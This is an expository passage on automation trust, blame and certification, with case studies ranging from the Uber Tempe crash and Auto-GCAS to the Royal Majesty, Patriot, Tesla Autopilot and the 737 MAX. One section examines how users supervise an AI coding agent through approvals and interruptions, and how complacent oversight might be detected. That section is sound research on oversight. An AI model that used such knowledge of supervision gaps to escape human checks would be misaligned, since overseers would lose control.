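Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft, each flying alone in a simulator, and found no significant difference in their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. Pilots also answer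 for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's demand for accountability may add little, whereas for a student it is new.

Telling people that they are responsible may do even less. *Check the box!* examines people who use an AI system to select job candidates. It distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. People checked the system more thoroughly after learning about its errors, but not after being told about their responsibility. A notice that the software struggles in fog would probably help the drone pilot more than a notice that he is responsible for every landing.

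### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, though in a car it is the driver who is protected.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had ignored problems with the filters for weeks and the instruments had misled the operators.

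Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and that the manufacturer had already begun replacing those sensors on other aircraft.

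Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes in both cases, but she objects to explanations that stop there. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to know that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had traced them to the software. She therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it. She relies on a few well-known accidents chosen to illustrate the idea, and she writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

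Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested part of the argument in an experiment, reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They had 250 people read about a car that drove itself for a long time, then suddenly signalled its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and crashed. The versions differed in whether he had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or letting his mind wander.

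On a 100-point scale, participants blamed the driver about 56 points more than the manufacturer and 65 points more than the car itself. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they blamed him about ten points more than an attentive driver and shifted none of the blame to the manufacturer.

The participants may be right to blame a distracted driver more. If he chose to read the news, he caused his own inability to react, much as a drunk driver does. That justification is weaker if his mind merely wandered, since this happens to almost anyone who watches a machine for long enough. Yet the participants blamed him about equally in both cases.

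Other studies suggest that blame depends on how a system presents the human's role. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. When the AI was fully autonomous, they put more responsibility on the other parties who could be liable. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame by adding a supervisor, even if that person could do nothing useful.

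### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The case is a good test of Elish's argument because investigators examined both the driver and the company.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software kept reclassifying her, so it could not predict her path, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. Elish adds that Uber's software disabled the Volvo's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

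Bus & Motorcoach News reports that video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking away from the road, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She told NTSB investigators that she had been monitoring the car's interface and had not used her phones, but Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

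In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, and Arizona's weak supervision.

The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE (2023).

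The criminal outcome fits Elish's argument, since the only person convicted was the person in the driver's seat. The rest of the case fits less well, because the official investigation did not protect the company's reputation and Vasquez was not powerless. Nobody could have done much in the 1.2 seconds between the software's recognition of the emergency and the impact, but a driver who was watching the road might have seen Herzberg earlier and braked.

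Uber should have expected its drivers' attention to lapse. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation was equally reliable throughout became poor at catching its failures after about 20 minutes, and Vasquez had been operating the car for about 19. But the experimenters had given those people other tasks to do, whereas Vasquez, if she was watching a video, had chosen to watch it.

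### What a supervisor owes

The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes a different view from Elish. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, he sees a person and an automated car as partners of unequal rank. The car may do most of the driving, but people set its goals, start it and supervise it, so they should answer for what it does. On this view, someone who takes a job as a safety driver has promised to pay attention, and the promise still holds when the job is dull. Bystanders like Herzberg depend on that promise and have no say in how the company designs the job.

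A supervisor can promise to watch a system, but not that watching will be enough to prevent failure. A drone pilot who watches a film instead of his screens has broken his duty even if nothing happens, but a pilot who is handling an emergency on one drone when another fails has not. Whether the second pilot could reasonably have done better depends largely on the company, which decided how many drones to give him.

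A driver and her employer can both be wholly at fault, the driver for watching a video and the employer for a test programme that relied on one tired person never doing so. Companies can also avoid creating such a job. Elish notes that Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver.

### Three legal answers

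American aviation law traditionally holds the operator responsible. Elish cites a federal rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, and says courts have consistently upheld it even though autopilots now do most of the flying. Recent law on automated cars divides responsibility differently.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of the responsibility for a self-driving car to the company. To get a car authorised, a company must serve as its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when it gives a proper warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can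 drive itself. The government has been bringing the Act into force in stages and planned to finish in the second half of 2027.

The Tesla case in Florida shows how a jury may divide responsibility when no such line exists. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which requires the driver's constant attention, reached for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through a junction in Key Largo, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. (Federal investigators have examined Autopilot's safety record separately.)

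The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for many systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The Act also does not settle who must compensate a victim.

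| Legal answer | What the operator must do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act | Take over after a proper warning | Answer for how the car drives itself |
| Florida verdict | Pay attention throughout (67% responsible) | Pay for its own share of the harm (33%) |
| EU AI Act | Oversee the system with suitable training | Make effective oversight possible |

The British rules would probably not have protected the safety driver in Tempe. They protect a user-in-charge only in an authorised vehicle, and Uber's was a test vehicle that needed constant supervision. People who supervise unfinished systems may therefore benefit least from the new law, even though they face the highest risk of failure.

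### Whether clear liability improves calibration

Under a clear liability rule, operators know in advance what they must answer for, which is fairer than letting them find out in court. But the rule may not make their trust match the machine's performance. The accountability experiments compared people who had to justify themselves with people who did not, so they didn't test one liability rule against another. Fewer errors on a simulated task also don't show how an operator would behave with a career at stake.

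A clear rule about responsibility could even make operators worse at choosing when to rely on a system. Suppose a drone's software judges landings better than the pilot does in clear weather but worse in fog. If the pilot must answer for every accident that happens when he follows the software, but his employer excuses honest mistakes in his own judgement, his safest course is never to follow it, and 80 judgements in 100 will be correct. If the employer instead excuses him whenever he follows the software and punishes him for overruling it wrongly, his safest course is always to follow it, even in fog, and 88 in 100 will be correct.

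Both rules are clear, but both fall short of the 92 he could reach by relying on the software only in clear weather. He might know exactly how good the software is in each case, so a trust questionnaire would not reveal a problem. To encourage him to use that knowledge, a rule would have to treat mistaken decisions to follow the software and to overrule it the same way, and judge both by what he could have known at the time.

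## What operators did with systems in service

Researchers who study systems in service see operators who have worked with the same machine for years, rarely meet a fault and face real danger when they do. A laboratory cannot recreate these conditions, such as a drone pilot's knowledge that a falling drone could kill somebody, or his experience of a thousand uneventful flights.

Researchers have less control when they study systems in service. Software, training and staff all change during a study, and there is seldom a comparison group. Accident investigators can reconstruct what a crew did, but they have no record from before the accident of how far the crew trusted the machine. When they blame "overreliance", they usually infer the attitude from the behaviour, which risks the circular reasoning that Moray found in research on complacency.

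The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is a rare exception, because researchers questioned its pilots every year as it came into use.

### A jet that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented or because a hard turn drains the blood from their heads and they pass out. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and estimates that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) can prevent 98% of them. When Auto-GCAS detects that a jet is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Earlier devices only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not act on.

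Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so its designers had to make it tolerable as well as effective. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. It makes sense for avoiding collisions to come last, because the system can't prevent a crash if it has annoyed the pilot into turning it off.

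To find out what pilots would consider a nuisance, the engineers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this they worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when a full pull-up would still clear the ground. Suppose, as an invented example, that pilots usually pull up 1.5 seconds before that last moment. If the system steps in four seconds before it, it interrupts a pilot who has the dive under control. If the system waits until the final 1.5 seconds, a capable pilot would normally have acted already, so there is a good chance that this pilot can't act.

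Pilots can also see a recovery coming. Two chevrons on the display in front of the pilot move towards each other as the danger grows, and meet when the system is about to act.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons, and the recovery, which was the one they had learned in training. The researchers worried that pilots might come to trust the system too much. A pilot who believes it will always save him may fly more aggressively, and the chevrons show him exactly how close to the ground he can go.

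### Three years with F-16 pilots

Operational pilots were harder to convince. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce resistance" from them during the system's long development. Lyons's *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021) summarises what happened between 2015 and 2018, after the system entered service.

| Year of study | Interviews | Survey responses | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
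| First | 168 | 142 | Varied widely, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Second | 131 | 100 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Third | 103 | 77 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The activation rate is presumably the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors added to their uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off, and others turned it off to fly in formation.

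Saves did much to change pilots' minds. An early save strongly increased trust. Lyons describes a later one, which rescued a student and was caught on video, as the tipping point. It is probably the incident that Fighter Sweep, a website for military aviation enthusiasts, recounts second by second. The student's jet was diving at 55 degrees and more than 600 knots while his instructor repeatedly shouted at him to recover. Auto-GCAS pulled the jet up at 8,760 feet. By the third year the video had become "kind of legendary" among pilots.

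A save of this kind is unusually good evidence because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed. In most cases when a machine intervenes, nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a count of 13 pilots. Other pilots can't learn from a save how often the system will interrupt them for no reason.

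Unwanted activations damaged pilots' trust less than laboratory experiments on false alarms would suggest. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report that in the first year's interviews, activations had not hurt the system's reputation, and pilots blamed its faults on hardware problems. In the second year, pilots grew concerned about a new kind of nuisance. By the third, they understood it, could predict it and knew a fix was coming, and their trust rose despite it. This fits Lee and See's claim that trust survives a fault more easily when it rests on several kinds of information.

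Familiarity with the system seems to have mattered more than general flying experience. The test pilots had seen it work in trials and already trusted it, while many operational pilots in the first year had only heard stories about it. The Air Force later made it part of pilots' training, along with a related function that lets pilots order the same recovery themselves. New pilots, unlike veterans, therefore learned to fly with the system. The yearly results don't separate the two groups, so it isn't clear whether sceptical veterans changed their minds or trusting newcomers became a larger share of the pilots.

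The rise may have other explanations. Fewer pilots took part each year, and those who disliked the system may have been the first to drop out. The engineers were also improving the system, partly in response to the interviews, so trust may have risen because the system had become more trustworthy. Ho and colleagues judged that first-year pilots mostly trusted the system appropriately, with a healthy scepticism. The "very high and universal" trust two years later is harder to assess. It would be well calibrated if pilots still remembered that the system can't prevent 2% of crashes, but their general ratings would not show whether they did.

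### Pilots who don't climb when told to

Auto-GCAS works without the pilot's cooperation, but the older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners usually needs it. When two aircraft are on course to come dangerously close, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Its designers assumed that crews would start to do so within about five seconds.

In a 2007 article on TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used monitoring data from the Boston area to compare pilots' responses to climb instructions with the response the system assumed. Only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction, but too slowly or too gently. The remaining 24% went the opposite way.

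This is disuse on a large scale, by highly trained pilots whose own lives were at risk. It doesn't necessarily show undertrust, because a pilot may react slowly out of surprise, or may see the other aircraft out of the window and decide he doesn't need to climb. That decision will often be right, because TCAS has to give its instructions before anyone can be certain of a collision, and most of the aircraft involved would have missed each other anyway.

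However, a pilot can look at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path, and the other aircraft's crew are following instructions that depend on him following his. In 2002, a controller told a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, to descend while its TCAS was telling the crew to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and collided with a cargo jet that was descending as its own TCAS had instructed. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. A pilot who follows his own judgement over TCAS therefore also makes the TCAS in the other cockpit less trustworthy.

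### Off course for a day and a half

The cruise ship that Lee and See mention as an example of misuse was the *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. According to a safety letter from the NTSB (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver could no longer find the ship's position by satellite, so it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The ship drifted steadily to the west-southwest until it ran aground near Nantucket the following night, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

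NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the receiver announced the change only by chirping like a wristwatch for one second and then displaying the abbreviations "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. Nothing was connected to its socket for a louder external alarm. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for this, so the autopilot kept steering by the data. The officers knew what the abbreviations meant and had seen them before, but all of them testified that they didn't notice them on this voyage.

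The captain repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge, looked at the hourly positions on the chart and compared the ship's track with the radar map. The chart and the map agreed because both took the ship's position from the same faulty receiver. The bridge also had an independent radio navigation system, but the officers treated it as a backup. After the grounding, it showed the correct position.

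The officers had other clues. The captain asked them whether they had seen the buoys that marked the shipping lane. The chief officer had picked up an object on radar where he expected the first buoy and assumed it was the buoy, though he couldn't see it in the glare of the sunset. The second officer told the captain he had seen the next one when he hadn't. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights that should have been out of sight, and then pale water straight ahead, the second officer took no action.

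His testimony is stronger evidence of overtrust than most accidents provide. The officer gave the GPS as his reason for reporting a buoy he had not seen, so the investigators didn't have to infer overtrust from a missed display. The NTSB listed overreliance first among the probable causes, but it also blamed the cruise line for poor training and the equipment's designers for how its parts worked together. Each part did roughly what its maker intended, but the weakness was in the connection between the GPS receiver and the autopilot. None of the officers had worked with an integrated bridge before joining this company's ships.

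### One minute to decide

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery misidentified a Royal Air Force Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radar. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's crew had to press a button to confirm the launch, and they did so, killing both airmen.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not answer the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a limited picture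 of the aircraft around it. Engineers had programmed the computer to recognise such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the resulting criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

Later in the campaign, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The two incidents were a tiny fraction of allied flights but a large share of the occasions on which Patriot units fired. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, counted about 41,000 allied flights in the 30 days of the war, so there was roughly one mistaken shooting for every 20,000 flights. But there were very few real targets. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that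 American units fired in 11 engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft.

(Neither figure is the system's true error rate. Many of the flights never came near a Patriot battery, and crews may have declined to fire on other aircraft that the system misidentified.)

The crews had little chance to learn any of this. Hawley, an Army researcher who studied the shootings at a general's request, found that earlier tests had revealed the system's tendency to misclassify aircraft. The developers did not fully correct it, and the crews' training did not cover it. Instead, the Army drilled crews in fixed routines and taught them to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Hawley traces the problem to engineers who automated tasks without working out what people would still have to do. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse of automation leading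 to misuse.

The training made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew that stopped to debate each target might be dead before it fired, and the Defense Science Board judged that the system had dealt successfully with enemy missiles in Iraq. But after training crews for that kind of attack, the Army sent them into airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, but that would have helped the first crew only if they had also had more information or more time.

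### Drivers who had time to brake

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from traffic, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It kept 467 and set aside the others, about half, because Autopilot was not in use, another driver was at fault, or there was too little information.

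| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to deal with | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |
| The car left the road where tyres had little grip, such as in the wet | 145 |

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes involving Autopilot in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to play a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least ten. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive given how freely they could use it, and that drivers expected it to do more than it could.

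Five seconds is a long time for a driver who is watching the road. But the figures cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who saw a parked fire engine and braked in time. They also don't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. To determine that, the agency would have needed reliable figures for comparable driving with and without Autopilot, but Tesla didn't learn of every crash.

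In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update that strengthened warnings and checks on the driver's attention. On the day NHTSA closed that investigation, it opened another into whether the recall was enough, noting that part of the update was optional and that drivers could reverse it. By May 2024 it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Again, nobody could tell from that number whether the update had helped without knowing how far those cars had driven.

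In all three cases several things broke down together.

| Case | Competence | Predictability | Training | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | The autopilot could not recognise invalid position data | The receiver's change of mode was easy to miss | Officers had too little training in the integrated bridge | One-second alarm and small display |
| Patriot | The software mistook friendly aircraft for missiles | Testers knew of the weakness, but crews did not | Crews practised routines and learned to trust the system | Displays did not suit skies full of friendly aircraft |
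| Autopilot | It could not deal with every obstacle or slippery road | Drivers expected it to handle more than it could | Owners did not have to take any | Weak checks on drivers' attention |

The predictability column is the most consistent. Each machine had a weakness that its makers or testers knew about or could have discovered, but the people who depended on it were not thinking of that weakness when it mattered. Better hardware would have prevented some of these accidents, but an officer who expected the GPS to fail quietly, or a Patriot crew who had practised with misidentified aircraft, might have prevented them with the hardware they had.

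### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Accident reports describe how operators behaved when something went wrong. Records of ordinary use are rarer, but companies that run AI systems now collect them in large numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software and runs commands on the user's computer. Users can approve each action themselves or have actions approved automatically while they watch.

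Experienced users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. About 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in roughly 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9% (a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next). The rise in automatic approval may therefore not reflect growing complacency.

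Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Nahavandi calls the first approach being "in the loop" and the second being "on the loop".

That reading is plausible, but a higher rate of interruption doesn't prove better supervision. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would tend to rise as people stopped approving each step, even if they caught no more mistakes. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

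MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes a definition of complacency from aviation safety reporting as a lack of vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". By this definition, low vigilance is complacency only when the assumption behind it is unjustified. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 12 turns out of every 100, and an experienced user interrupts nine. He is supervising very well if all nine interruptions fall on turns with mistakes, but if he interrupts at random, he will catch only about one. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases, so to tell calibrated trust from complacency, researchers would have to check what the agent was doing when people interrupted and, more laboriously, when they didn't.

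Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that staff adjusted their supervision to the agent's reliability. But complacent supervisors would also have intervened less, and the average success rate may obscure occasional serious mistakes.

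### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

Some of the laboratory findings apply well to systems in service. Bahner and colleagues' students learned more from practising with failures than from a warning, and the Patriot crews had received neither the practice nor the warning. False alarms also mattered to the Air Force's test pilots as much as one would expect from the experiments.

In Guo and Yang's data, a failure lowered most people's trust more than a success raised it. Among F-16 pilots, however, a single video of the system saving a colleague's life raised trust more than a run of unexplained activations lowered it. The stakes may explain the difference, since a simulated drone that finds a threat only earns its operator a point. The pilots also hadn't witnessed the save in person, and the experiments rarely let participants share stories about what they had seen. Lee and See's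 example of gossip about false alarms suggests that experiments should allow this.

Researchers also dispute how far distrust spreads from one machine to others. Lyons and others asked fighter pilots in a simulator to work with several drones, one of them unreliable. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that the unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not lower their trust in the others, contrary to some earlier research with other kinds of participants. Professional pilots may be better at telling a fault in one machine from a fault in the whole fleet. Lyons said the study needed repeating.

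Trust may also change over a longer period than an experiment can cover. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. They argue that both trust and the amount of it people need before they rely on a machine vary over time, and that the usual lists of factors that affect trust miss this change.

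Operators in service differed most from experimental subjects in vigilance. People in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues monitored steady automation well when they had nothing else to do. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a calm sea, good visibility and little else to do, yet for a day and a half none of them noticed two abbreviations on a screen. The safety driver in Tempe also had little to do except watch, but failed to do so. Having little else to do seems to keep people attentive during an experiment but not over a whole voyage, perhaps because they eventually find something else to do.

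Employers could test this at work, since nobody can keep volunteers in a laboratory for months. Airport security services already insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage to check whether staff notice them. A drone company could do the same with an occasional false camera image, as long as the software removed it before the pilot acted on it. The company would then know, before any accident, how closely its pilots were watching, which the investigators of the *Royal Majesty* could not find out.

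## What certification tests and what it does to trust

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. A regulator has to decide before a drone enters service, whereas a pilot can reconsider when the wind picks up. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) describes certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A scientist could estimate how often a drone is likely to crash and give a margin of error, but a regulator has to either approve or reject it.

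### From hazard to approval

Certification of a large airliner begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list what each system does, work out how each function could fail, and judge the worst effect of each failure on the aircraft and the people in it. A broken reading lamp has no effect on safety, but a jammed elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose, could kill everyone on board.

These judgements determine the requirements. Under American and European guidance, a failure that slightly adds to the crew's work may happen as often as once in 1,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure may happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault can be enough to cause it. The manufacturer then gathers evidence that the design meets the requirements, using calculations, inspections, laboratory tests and test flights. If the regulator is satisfied with the evidence,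 it approves the design for particular conditions. The approval may exclude flight in ice or require two pilots.

NASA's procedure is similar. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites the agency's handbook, which defines certification as an audit in which an authority reviews evidence from testing and other checks. NASA certifies a design once, however many copies it builds. This works well for a valve but less well for software that changes every month.

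The FAA asks for less evidence when an accident would do less harm. It has certified small delivery drones based largely on test flights, which a drone must complete without crashing or losing control. Airliner manufacturers could not rely as heavily on test flights because they would need far too many.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, testers need a run so long that a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

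e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3/*r*

For a rate of one in a billion hours, that means three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log that many. If the system failed once, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest tolerated rate | Failure-free hours needed to show it | Software objectives under DO-178C |
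|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 26 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 62 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 69 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 71 |

The same arithmetic applies to delivery drones. To show that its drones crash less than once in a million flights, a company would need three million flights without a crash. A hub that made 1,150 deliveries a day would take just over seven years. If the company changed the software every month, each version would make only about 35,000 flights from that hub, enough to show a crash rate below roughly one in 11,500. Flights with the old version are still some evidence about the new one if the change was small, but the formula doesn't show how much.

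The formula also assumes that future flights will resemble the test flights. Thirty-five thousand deliveries in Dallas sunshine are weak evidence about snow.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by building in a spare. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Testers can check each pump's rate in 300,000 hours. The calculation works because pumps wear out separately. But two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so a second copy offers little protection against a programming error.

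### Rules about how to write software

Since nobody can test software for long enough, regulators look at how the manufacturer produced it. The aviation industry's main software standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for planning, writing and checking a program. For example, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and for the most dangerous functions, somebody other than the author must check much of the work. The table shows how many objectives apply at each level of severity.

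The standard also determines how thoroughly engineers must test a program's logic. Suppose a drone should lower its parcel only if the ground is clear and the drone is steady. For software at the most critical level, testers must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions met, one with only the ground obstructed, and one with only the drone swaying. Ten conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 well-chosen tests could be enough.

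Some programmes add their own restrictions. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Joint Strike Fighter, whose coding rules forbid routines that call themselves and code that can never run. The paper notes that rules this strict allow only the simplest automation.

Nobody has shown that a program which meets all 71 objectives will fail less than once in a billion hours. The objectives make mistakes less likely, and software errors have seldom caused crashes in airliners' long service record, but that is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate. The rules mainly check whether the software meets its requirements. If the requirements are wrong, even a careful manufacturer will produce software that does the wrong thing.

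### The pilots Boeing assumed

That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

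The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's hazard analysis had classified a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem at once and correct it. Certification rules allow a single sensor fault to cause a major failure, but not a catastrophic one. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would lose control, it would have had to classify the failure as catastrophic, and could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

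Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but it simulated only the unwanted tail movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to diagnose at once. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but a congressional investigation found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

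A rough calculation shows how much depended on the assumption. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If one crew in 100 then loses control, the aircraft will crash once in ten million hours, or 100 times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures. The limit allows no more than one crew in 10,000 to lose control. Boeing would have needed 30,000 simulated emergencies without a loss of control to show that, by the formula for failure-free tests. Even then, the tests would not prove that crews would do as well in flight, because pilots in a simulator expect trouble.

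The pilots couldn't calibrate their trust in MCAS because most of them didn't know it existed. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave the system out of the flight manual. After the first crash, Boeing told crews how to switch off the motor that moved the tail. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

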